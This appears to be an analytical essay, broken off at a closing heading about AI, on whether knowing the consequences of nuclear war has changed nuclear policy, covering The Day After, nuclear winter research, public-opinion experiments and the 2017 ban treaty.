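For the first hour of *The Day After*, a farming family near Kansas City plans a wedding and a surgeon goes to work, while radios and televisions report a crisis over Berlin. Then American missiles rise from silos in the fields. In a sequence of about three minutes, Soviet warheads burn and vaporise people in the city. The survivors lose their hair. A farmer learns that he must scrape the topsoil off his land before he can plant again, and squatters kill him. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* notes that the film never makes clear which country struck first. A closing caption warns that a real attack would probably be worse.

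Earlier films of nuclear tests showed explosions from miles away, over an empty atoll or desert. This film showed victims in familiar kitchens and hospital wards, so it should have been a much better test of whether seeing the bomb's effects changes what people want done about nuclear weapons.

Freeze groups used the broadcast as free advertising. They got copies in advance, organised viewing parties and printed discussion guides. They tried to look like ordinary citizens, and one organiser suggested using the American flag. The argument with conservatives made the audience larger. The editor William F. Buckley joked that he would send off for one of the activists' "nuclear war prevention kits", and the Reverend Jerry Falwell demanded equal time for people who believed in deterrence.

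### How the White House answered

Kevin Hopkins, who ran a White House information office, had a better idea of how to respond to the film. He saw it on 2 November and found it "well-done and powerful". In a memorandum the next day, included in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *The Day After* (2022), he warned conservatives not to complain about the film's dialogue, its politics or the network's decision to show it. He also told them not to argue over how destructive a nuclear war would be, since a full-scale one would end civilisation. He thought they should accept that nobody could win a nuclear war and discuss how to prevent one.

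Hopkins attached a draft speech for Reagan to give just before the broadcast. It said that everything in the film could happen under a freeze, because thousands of warheads would still be aimed at American cities. This was a good argument, since the film showed what existing weapons could do and a freeze would have left them all in place. An audience member made the same point on air that night, and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had just announced the theory of nuclear winter, could reply only that a freeze would be an excellent first step.

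Reagan did not give the speech, but the administration followed much the same line. Powell describes a 9 November plan to send talking points to officials and friendly columnists, brief military bases, and offer Pentagon speakers to local talk shows. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC right after the film. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said this view had been the basis of American policy for decades. When the presenter asked what citizens could do, Shultz suggested they support the president's proposals.

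### What the film did to its audience

Several groups of researchers had prepared for the broadcast. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans across the country that evening, some before the film and some after it. Views of nuclear war and defence spending hardly changed. Support for Reagan unexpectedly rose, as support for presidents often does in an international crisis. The researchers also examined calls and letters to Congress, the White House and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new mass campaign.

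A survey taken within hours can't detect a slow change of mind, but little else could have happened between the two sets of interviews to affect the answers. The result also has some other support. *Time* reported a poll in which more people backed Reagan's nuclear policies after the film and fewer expected a war. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll that found no change in support for the freeze, though this is probably the same research, since William Adams, who co-wrote it, taught there.

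Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) asked different questions in *Fallout From The Day After* and got different results. They interviewed the same households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second interviews, people were thinking more about nuclear war. They thought they were less likely to survive one, and fewer wanted to. They were also less confident that they could help prevent one, but more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities. That increase was greatest among people who had seen the film.

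Many of the other changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, which was hard to avoid, but it might also be due to the news. The missiles reached Britain and the Soviet delegation left Geneva within the same few weeks, and both events could have made people gloomier whatever was on television. Nearly everyone in the country was exposed to both the publicity and the news, so the survey can't fully separate their effects.

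The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also compared answers from before and after the broadcast, in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985). They found that the film did more to make people think and learn about nuclear war than to change their opinions on defence policy.

These studies are more consistent than they first appear. Most viewers already thought nuclear war would be horrible and favoured a mutual freeze, so the film had little left to persuade them of. People disagreed about whether more missiles or fewer would prevent a war, and the film gave no evidence on that. A news programme followed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the issue. One thought the film was a slap in the face for the complacent, and the other thought it was propaganda to make Americans disarm.

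The same was true of *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series with the opposite politics, about life under Soviet occupation. According to an Ethics and Public Policy Center essay (1987) that is hostile to *The Day After*, Adams asked viewers about military spending before and after the series. The share who thought spending was too high fell from 45 to 42 percent, and the share who thought it was too low stayed at 15 percent.

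Schofield and Pavelchak's finding about confidence may matter more to campaigners than the opinion polls do. In a study of American high-school seniors that Powell discusses, students who worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics than average, while those who expected it to destroy humanity were less interested. A frightening film can leave some viewers worried and others despairing. The intentions people reported after *The Day After* may have been sincere, but no surge of new activists followed.

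National fear had already begun to ease. Powell averaged the results of 44 poll questions about whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. About 40 percent of respondents thought so in 1982, 39 percent in 1983 and 23 percent by 1991. The questions covered different periods, so small differences mean little, but the averages show no sign of a jump after the film.

### What moved Reagan

The film may have mattered more through its effect on Reagan, who watched it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public did. Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, caused "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy." An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that shortly after seeing it he spoke of his dream that nuclear weapons would be "banished from the face of the Earth", and then turns to the missile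 treaty of 1987.

Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was very effective and "left me greatly depressed." But he concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy. He went ahead with the Pershing missile deployment the next month, and Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy.

Reagan's language had also begun to change much earlier. In a radio address in April 1982, as the freeze movement was spreading, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and told the protesters that he was with them. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The historian Paul Lettow traces Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons to the 1940s. When Reagan visited the American air defence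 headquarters in 1979, he was disturbed to learn that nothing could stop even one incoming missile. There is at least as much reason to credit the protests as the film for the change in his language, because he was responding to the protesters eighteen months before he saw it.

That autumn Reagan also attended a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war, which he had been in no hurry to hear. He called it "a most sobering experience" and later wrote that it resembled the film in several ways. Some people at the Pentagon still thought such a war was winnable, and he thought they were crazy. Eisenhower and Kennedy had also disliked their briefings, but both went on to buy more weapons.

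NATO held an exercise called Able Archer from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and later that month a Soviet warning system had wrongly reported American missiles, but the officer on duty judged it a false alarm. During Able Archer the Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians still disagree about how serious the danger was. WNYC Studios' *The Day After, Today* describes Moscow as preparing for war because it believed that the exercise concealed a real attack. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the danger had been serious, but the CIA had judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

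On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, in which he imagined a Russian couple and an American couple sheltering from the rain together and finding they have much in common. The political scientist Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), treats this speech as the turning point and Able Archer as a main cause. The dates make it doubtful that Able Archer was a main cause, because the most alarming reports, from a KGB officer spying for Britain, seem to have reached Reagan only later in 1984. But he had already written in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them.

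Reagan also had more ordinary reasons for giving the speech. Shultz had been pressing for talks since early 1983. The new missiles were arriving in Europe, so Reagan could say he was negotiating from strength. He also faced an election in November. The speech contained no new offer on missiles. The events of autumn 1983 probably made Reagan keener to talk, but they did not change what he was willing to give up.

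### What moved Gorbachev

Brezhnev and his two successors died between November 1982 and March 1985, so Reagan had no lasting Soviet negotiating partner until Mikhail Gorbachev took over. Gorbachev was 54 and wanted to reform the economy. Western estimates put Soviet military spending at around 15 percent of national output or more, compared with about 6 percent in the United States. Before his second meeting with Reagan, Gorbachev warned his colleagues that unless they made concessions, they would be drawn into an arms race they could not win.

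The cost of the arms race helps explain why Gorbachev wanted limits on nuclear weapons, but earlier Soviet leaders had faced much the same burden and responded by building more of them. Gorbachev also listened to different people. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists and physicians from both sides gave him specific proposals and the arguments to defend them against his own military. They were an epistemic community like the one behind the ABM Treaty, but this time the new leader was looking for ideas.

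One of these proposals was to stop testing. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov, who treated Kremlin leaders, had founded an international physicians' movement against nuclear war in 1980. Lown urged Soviet officials to halt their tests without waiting for the United States. Gorbachev stopped testing for a year and a half, starting on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The moratorium failed to start a mutual halt. The United States went on testing, and its officials said that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests.

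The protest movement helped to break the Soviet habit of resisting foreign inspections. Khrushchev had quarrelled with Kennedy over two or three inspections a year. In July 1986, soon after the Chernobyl reactor accident, a private American group set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and American scientists lived beside the site with the instruments. The group had arranged this with the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev.

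Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve long-range weapons and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe, and he stopped insisting that British and French weapons count on the American side. By the second afternoon they were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme, to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons had brought him to the talks, but it also led him to refuse Gorbachev's condition, because he believed missile defence was the way to a world without nuclear missiles.

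Gorbachev had made all the offers depend on SDI. Andrei Sakharov, who had returned from internal exile in December, argued publicly in February 1987 that this was a mistake, because cheap countermeasures could defeat any such defence. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists had been saying for years that the country need not copy it. At the end of that month Gorbachev separated the offer on medium-range missiles from the rest. Some of his political advisers had recommended the same step, so the scientists were not solely responsible. But they had made it much easier to believe that SDI was no reason to delay a treaty.

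### Who gets the credit for the INF Treaty?

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each sent inspectors to watch the other.

The treaty largely followed Reagan's "zero option" of November 1981, in which the United States offered to cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. The treaty went further by including shorter-range missiles. Many people in Washington, including some who favoured the 1981 offer, had expected Moscow to refuse it because the American missiles were still only planned.

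Supporters of rearmament say the treaty shows they were right, because the Soviet Union would not give up its SS-20s for nothing, and once the American Pershing missiles were in place it could get them removed in return. Gorbachev later compared the Pershings to a pistol held to his country's head. If the marchers in Bonn and London had got their way in 1983, there would have been no American missiles to bargain with. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who credits the protests with the treaty. But the deployment at first led only to the Soviet walkout from Geneva and more Soviet missiles in Eastern Europe. Nothing improved until Moscow had a new leader, which suggests that the Pershings gave Gorbachev a reason to make a deal but would not have forced just any Soviet leader to make one.

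David Cortright, a former director of SANE, argues in *Peace Works* (1993) that the zero option was the protesters' idea. West German opponents of the missiles had been calling for a "zero solution", and Reagan made his offer five weeks after the large demonstration in Bonn. Wittner adds, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), that protest pushed Reagan into negotiating at all and that Gorbachev's advisers borrowed ideas from Western peace campaigners. Both men sympathise with the movement, but their case on the zero option is strong, because even officials who hoped the Soviets would refuse wanted an offer that would look good in Europe.

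The West had made the offer to satisfy the public, so it was hard to take back once Gorbachev accepted it. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger warned that the treaty would weaken the defence of Europe, and some allied governments were uneasy. Reagan, who had wanted such an agreement all along, could answer that the West had been demanding it for six years. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

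Of the three explanations, Gorbachev's change of course best explains the treaty's timing. The American missiles help to explain why he found it worth signing, and the protests help to explain why the zero option was on offer. The freeze itself never became policy. *The Day After* has the weakest claim to influence, since Reagan offered the zero option two years before he saw the film. Craig, whose book is reviewed in the Arms Control Association's *Apocalypse Television*, nevertheless credits the film in the book's subtitle with helping to end the Cold War.

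## Does knowing the full consequences change nuclear policy?

Three weeks before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, American scientists announced that a nuclear war might cool the planet and ruin harvests even in countries that no bomb had hit. They called this effect nuclear winter. Nobody has ever seen one, so the way governments responded to the warning helps to show whether knowing about a danger can change policy before anyone has experienced it.

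Campaigners have long believed that knowing the full consequences can change nuclear policy. IPPNW, the physicians' movement that Bernard Lown and Yevgeny Chazov founded, begins its teaching guide, the *HINW Educational Kit* (2026), with the words "Understanding a problem is the first step toward changing it."

### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city sets fire to buildings, vehicles and fuel across many square kilometres. If enough of these fires merge, they become a firestorm, which pulls in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards. The smoke contains soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight.

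The effect on the climate depends on how high the soot rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain. Soot that gets there absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, so it can stay for years while winds spread it around the globe.

Less sunlight then reaches the surface, and the land cools much faster than the oceans. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. A drop of a few degrees shortens the growing season, and a cold spell at the wrong time can ruin a rice crop. The hot soot also damages the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light gets through once the sky clears.

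Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 rose to 23 kilometres and stayed up for more than eight months, and Hiroshima's firestorm also sent smoke very high. But a modern city of concrete and steel may burn quite differently from a forest or from the wooden Hiroshima of 1945.

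### How cold would it get?

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous forest fires. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan realised that burning cities would produce even more smoke. They had studied volcanic eruptions and Martian dust storms, as *Physics Today* noted in 1985. Their paper, *Nuclear winter*, appeared in *Science* in December 1983, and scientists call it TTAPS after their initials.

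The main case in the TTAPS paper was a war of 5,000 megatons. For many wars of about that size, the paper estimated that smoke and dust would circle the Earth within two weeks. Daylight could fall to a few percent of normal, and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. But computers were slow, so the group modelled a single column of air over the middle of a continent, with no ocean to warm it. They also used the year's average sunshine, so the results don't show how a war in July would differ from one in January, when the north is already cold. *Climate and Smoke*, by Turco, Toon and colleagues, later described these results as first-order estimates.

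*Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) used a three-dimensional model with weather, seasons and some heat from the oceans. It found that northern land would cool by about 10 °C in summer, which was closer to a "nuclear autumn". Even that much cooling would destroy most of that year's northern harvest. By 1990 the TTAPS team had lowered its own estimates, according to *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990).

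Research mostly stopped until 2007, when faster computers let scientists simulate a whole decade and the full height of the stratosphere. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) summarise the results in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*. In the simulations, the soot stayed up much longer than the early models had suggested. With 150 million tonnes of soot, which they think the American and Russian arsenals could still produce, summer temperatures would fall below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. With 5 million tonnes, their estimate for 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities, the world would cool by more than 1 °C. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, replied that an India-Pakistan war of that size probably wouldn't lift enough soot to have much effect.

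In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and their colleagues used these temperatures in models of crops and fisheries, and estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within about two years. The estimate may be too high because it assumes that countries stop trading food and farmers keep planting the same crops, but it also leaves out fallout and shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

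Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, describes newer modelling from the University of Exeter. The scientists simulated 5 million tonnes of soot above the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5 °C. But they chose the amount of soot at the start, so their result doesn't show how much soot a war would produce.

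The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review that Congress requested in 2021. The committee divided the problem into steps, from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and concluded that uncertainty accumulates at each one. It described four possible wars for future study, ranging from 2,000 warheads to a single one, but did not estimate their effects on the climate. It found that some of the largest gaps in knowledge concern fires and smoke, and noted that many older studies assumed far more warheads than countries now have. A United Nations panel plans to publish its own study in 2027.

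### Carl Sagan's campaign

Sagan, already famous for his television series *Cosmos*, publicized the theory before the journal published it. On 30 October 1983, his article *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) explained it to readers of *Parade*, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers. The next day he presented it to scientists and reporters in Washington and told them he wished it were only a ghost story, according to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. The theory made front pages around the world.

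Critics disliked that the group's results appeared in *Parade* before the scientific paper came out. Reason's sceptical *Nuclear Winter* (1985) treated the episode as an example of people using incomplete science for political ends. In the group's defence, it had shown its results to about a hundred scientists at a closed meeting in April 1983. But readers of *Parade* had no way to check them, and most other scientists couldn't until the paper was published.

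In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan (1983) argued that governments should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. Some of his group's calculations suggested that 100 megatons exploded over cities might be enough to cause one, so he called for fewer than 1,000 weapons. Unlike the freeze, such cuts would have removed most existing warheads. However, his target depended on an early climate model.

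His argument also appealed to self-interest. Suppose the United States destroyed every Soviet missile in a surprise attack and suffered no retaliation. Smoke from Soviet cities could still ruin American harvests, so the attack would be suicidal even if it succeeded. Scientists now call this "self-assured destruction". If leaders believed it, they would have a reason to give up plans to strike first, even if they cared little about people in other countries.

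The milder estimates damaged the campaign more than they lowered the expected danger. In a *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead and quoted Sagan's own remark that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence. Newspapers had widely publicised the earlier prediction of frozen continents, so a forecast of worldwide crop failure looked like a retreat. Sagan would probably have been in a stronger position if he had emphasised hunger from the start, although the story would have been less striking.

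### Washington's answer

Ronald Reagan accepted that nuclear winter was possible. In a February 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, he compared it to a year in the nineteenth century when a volcano brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do if one volcano could do that. He had already been saying for almost three years that nobody could win a nuclear war.

In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the danger of nuclear winter made deterrence more important and strengthened the case for Reagan's missile defence programme and his new weapons. The argument was self-serving but not illogical, because a government could try to limit the smoke from burning cities by aiming smaller, more accurate warheads at other targets, or by building defences to stop the missiles. The officials accepted the scientists' warning and used it to defend policies they already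 wanted. George Shultz had responded to *The Day After* in much the same way.

Edward Teller, who had played down the risk of fallout in the 1950s, now emphasised how little scientists knew about the climate after a war. He called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross observes that most scientists at universities and civilian agencies have supported the theory, while many of its strongest critics have worked at the weapons laboratories, which had much to gain from Reagan's spending. But Sagan's side had political aims too. Martin (1988) argues in *Nuclear winter* that politics influenced how much attention scientists gave the subject, some of the assumptions in their models, and the criticisms of those models.

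We can't judge who was right from their interests. The critics were correct that the first predicted temperatures were too low, and the Academies' committee still found large uncertainties forty years later. A government can treat this uncertainty as a reason to cut its arsenal if it wants to act cautiously, or as a reason to wait if it wants to keep its weapons.

### Did it move Gorbachev?

Soviet scientists worked on nuclear winter almost from the beginning. In 1983 Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the first three-dimensional simulation of it, which also produced severe cooling over land. Velikhov, who later advised Gorbachev, discussed the theory with scientists at the Washington meeting over a satellite link from Moscow. So the theory could easily reach the Soviet leadership.

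Moscow also found the theory useful. *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a report by American intelligence analysts, examined how sincerely Soviet leaders believed it, drawing on diplomats, foreign scientists and a Soviet scientist who had defected. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *The Kremlin's pipe dream* goes much further, claiming that the theory was part of a KGB disinformation operation. Soviet propagandists did use it against Reagan, but the published work began with Crutzen, who was working in West Germany, and a group of Americans.

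In 2000 Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that nuclear winter models made by Russian and American scientists had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. Robock and his co-authors cite this to argue that research on nuclear winter helped end the arms race. They also point out that the number of warheads in the world began to fall before the Soviet Union collapsed, so the collapse can't explain why the decline started.

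The argument has some weaknesses. It comes from nuclear winter scientists, who are judging the influence of their own field. Gorbachev gave his account about fifteen years after the events, when he led an international environmental organisation, and the story reflects well on him. The number of warheads also began to fall soon after he came to power, and he had many other reasons to want limits.

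The terms of the treaties don't reflect nuclear winter theory either. The INF Treaty removed a small part of the American and Soviet arsenals. START I let each side keep far more long-range warheads than Sagan thought safe, and Robock and his co-authors believe the weapons that remain could still cause a nuclear winter. If the theory had shaped the terms, we would expect some attempt to get below the number Sagan thought safe.

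Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, writes that historians have largely dismissed nuclear winter as a political movement. He disagrees, and finds that it influenced the debate over nuclear weapons in the United States and also resonated in the Soviet Union. Sovietologist (2008), a blogger on Soviet history, had never seen any evidence that the idea influenced Soviet nuclear strategy, and asked why this warning should have worked when scientists had been giving similar ones since the 1940s.

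*Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, by the historian Vladislav Zubok, is probably the best short account. Zubok considers the threat of nuclear disaster an important stimulus for Gorbachev and his colleagues. Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Zubok that they had listened to leading scientists who feared such a disaster. Even without climate models, Gorbachev had reason to fear one. He knew that a war would destroy his country, and in April 1986 he had to deal with a radioactive disaster at Chernobyl. Nuclear winter was one of several reasons for his policy.

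### One minute of information

Most people have since forgotten the theory of nuclear winter or never heard of it. To test whether a reminder would change their minds, Ingram (2023) surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States through an internet polling company in January 2023 for *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*. Only 3 percent of the British and 7.5 percent of the Americans said they knew a lot about the subject from recent media. Slightly more remembered it from the 1980s.

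Ingram gave half of the people in each country one minute to view two graphics about how nuclear winter works and how many people it might kill, and showed the other half no graphics. The smallest war in the graphics used about 0.1 percent of the American and Russian arsenals and killed more than 200 million people, according to *Public awareness of 'nuclear winter' too low given current risks, argues expert* (2023). Both groups then read fictional news reports in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized bombs over Ukraine and killed at least 15,000 people, and rated several possible responses. The table gives the number who supported a nuclear strike on Russia. The last row comes from subtracting the Democrats from the American total.

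| Group | Not shown the graphics | Shown the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 750 people in each half | 157 (20.9%) | 135 (18.0%) |
| United States, 750 people in each half | 158 (21.1%) | 131 (17.5%) |
| British Conservative voters | 38 (33.3%) | 27 (22.3%) |
| American Democratic voters | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) |
| All other Americans | 62 (about 17%) | 65 (about 20%) |

Support fell by about three percentage points in Britain and three and a half in the United States. Ingram describes all his figures as statistically significant, but neither country's total is significant by the usual test. With 750 people in each half, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven in Britain and one in thirteen in the United States. Combining the two countries lowers that to roughly one in forty, which is fair evidence of a small effect.

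Ingram emphasises that willingness to retaliate fell more among supporters of the parties then in government. The fall among Democrats is probably too large to be chance, but the rest of the American sample did not become less willing to retaliate. Researchers who look at many subgroups will usually find a striking result in one of them, so someone would need to repeat the experiment before we could say that Democrats respond differently.

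The graphics also gave the number of people the explosions would kill directly, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the climate information. Ingram asked his questions immediately after people saw the graphics, so the survey doesn't show whether the effect lasted. The report had not been peer reviewed (ScienceAlert, 2023).

The most encouraging result for campaigners may be that about four in five of the people who were shown no information did not support a nuclear strike, even after a Russian one. Large majorities in both countries preferred sanctions. Most people apparently didn't need to know about nuclear winter to think that nuclear retaliation was a bad idea.

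### The nuclear taboo

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a moral rule that developed after Hiroshima and made using the weapons nearly unthinkable. She argues that fear of retaliation can't explain every case, because the United States also held back in Vietnam, where its enemy had no nuclear weapons. The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, known as hibakusha, may have helped establish the rule by describing what happened to them. Their national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize for that work.

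If ordinary people had absorbed such a rule, they should refuse to use the bomb even when it would help them. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, and Benjamin Valentino, who teaches at Dartmouth College, tested this in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a study published in 2017. Their hypothetical scenario was meant to recreate Harry Truman's choice in 1945. Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the war stalls. The president can send the army on to Tehran, in which case about 20,000 more Americans would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

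YouGov, a polling company, presented the scenario to Americans in July 2015. The first published results covered 620 people, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*. When the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, about 56 percent preferred it to the ground invasion. When it would kill two million, about 48 percent still preferred it, and nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it. Respondents knew how many would die, yet a death toll twenty times higher reduced the share preferring the bomb by only about eight points.

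The Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* reports Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that "public opinion is unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president" considering a nuclear strike. Their study is good evidence that the public's taboo is weak. It provides less evidence about leaders, who might feel the responsibility more heavily. The scenario also made the bomb more attractive than it would usually be, because the strike was likely to work, it saved American soldiers, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

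Later experiments have both supported and qualified the main finding. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar surveys in the United States, Britain, France and Israel and again found considerable support for nuclear strikes (*Kettles of Hawks*, 2022). But when Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells gave Americans vivid details of what a strike would do to its victims, support fell (*Still Taboo?*, 2021). Descriptions of suffering may therefore persuade people more than numbers do, as the hibakusha have long assumed.

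Participants in Ingram's survey and these experiments answered questions about a war that had already started. Someone who would refuse to retaliate might still want a large arsenal to prevent the first attack, so the results don't show whether better-informed voters would demand arms control. They may even point to a problem for deterrence. If Americans were too worried about famine to retaliate and Russians were not, an American threat to retaliate would be less believable. Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, hinted at this in 2023 when he told the Academies' committee that the United States was open-minded about science and other nations weren't.

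### Diplomats who learned something new

Research on nuclear winter added relatively little to what American and Soviet leaders had known since the 1950s. It mattered much more to people in countries like Brazil or Indonesia, who learned that they might starve because of a war between other countries. In January 1985 the leaders of six countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, cited nuclear winter in a declaration from Delhi that called for a halt to the arms race.

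Governments without nuclear weapons returned to this argument after 2010, when they were tired of waiting for the disarmament talks that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. More than 100 governments sent diplomats to each one. The organisers asked what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors, and deliberately avoided the usual subjects of missile numbers and deterrence. Relief agencies answered that they could not help the survivors adequately.

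Hibakusha described their experiences, and people from places where governments had tested bombs also spoke. Climate scientists explained how a war between India and Pakistan could reduce harvests on the other side of the world. According to Robock, who spoke at the first two conferences, many of the diplomats were hearing this for the first time and "were energized to do something about it," though he is describing the effect of his own talks. The journal lists Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who organised the Vienna meeting, as a referee of the article in which Robock and colleagues report this. Kmentt knew better than almost anyone what had moved the delegates, but as an organiser he also had reason to think the conferences mattered.

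The diplomats chose to attend, and many of their governments had opposed nuclear weapons for decades, so they weren't a random sample. The conferences probably changed what these governments did more than what they believed. Austria ended the Vienna meeting with a pledge to close the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and well over 100 countries eventually joined the pledge. International law already banned biological and chemical weapons, and supporters could now argue that it should also ban nuclear weapons, the most destructive of all.

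### A treaty without the nuclear powers

The UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to start negotiations, and 135 countries took part the following year. On 7 July 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty's preamble mentions food security, human survival and the suffering of the hibakusha, the survivors of the atomic bombings. The negotiators wrote the campaigners' reasons into the text, which is unusually clear evidence that knowledge of the consequences influenced an agreement.

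Most of the countries that voted for the treaty had to give up very little to join it. They had no nuclear weapons and had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to get any, and many belonged to regional agreements that kept the weapons out. Even so, more than a third of them had not become full parties by the end of 2026. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they never intended to join, arguing that the treaty ignored the security problems that made deterrence necessary. Although most of the surviving hibakusha live in Japan, it has also stayed out because it relies on American nuclear protection.

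Learning about the consequences of nuclear war therefore led countries that could only be its victims to ban the weapons, but hardly changed the policies of countries that believed the weapons protected them. This difference fits the explanation based on strategic interest. Better climate models may do no more to persuade a nuclear-armed government to disarm than the secret casualty briefings of the 1950s did.

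Supporters reply that the treaty was always meant to stigmatize nuclear weapons, not to get nuclear powers to sign quickly. Once most of the world treats a weapon as illegitimate, they argue, banks become reluctant to finance it, allied governments find it harder to host, and leaders suffer more political damage for threatening to use it. Robock and his co-authors think nuclear-armed states are gradually beginning to feel this pressure. Supporters often cite the 1997 treaty against landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but afterward the legal trade in mines nearly disappeared and the United States used very few.

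The landmine treaty also shows how a stigma can weaken. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Those governments knew what mines do to civilians and had accepted the ban for years. Mines are much easier to give up than nuclear weapons, since armies have other ways to defend a border and no government thinks its survival depends on mines.

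The public in nuclear-armed countries does not clearly oppose the ban. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022), found that most Americans they surveyed in 2019 supported it, but support fell when people read the government's arguments against it. As with the freeze, public support has not made the ban an important election issue, and officials have resisted it with little difficulty.

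The stigma has so far had no visible effect on the number of weapons. In November 2026, the president of the General Assembly told the treaty's first review conference that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that he expected the total to grow (UA.News, *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN*, 2026). Delegates still wanted to spread knowledge of the consequences. Vietnam's ambassador asked for science and survivors' testimony to be "front and centre" (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*). The parties also agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of money, though the Los Angeles Times reports that they put off creating a trust fund.

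Supporters can fairly say that nine years is too short to judge a moral change, but they haven't said how long it should take. A claim about stigma would be easier to test if they named the first signs of it, such as an American ally joining the treaty or a nuclear-armed government citing humanitarian consequences as its reason for cutting its arsenal. Neither had happened by the end of 2026.

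## Which conditions made nuclear persuasion work, and does AI meet them?

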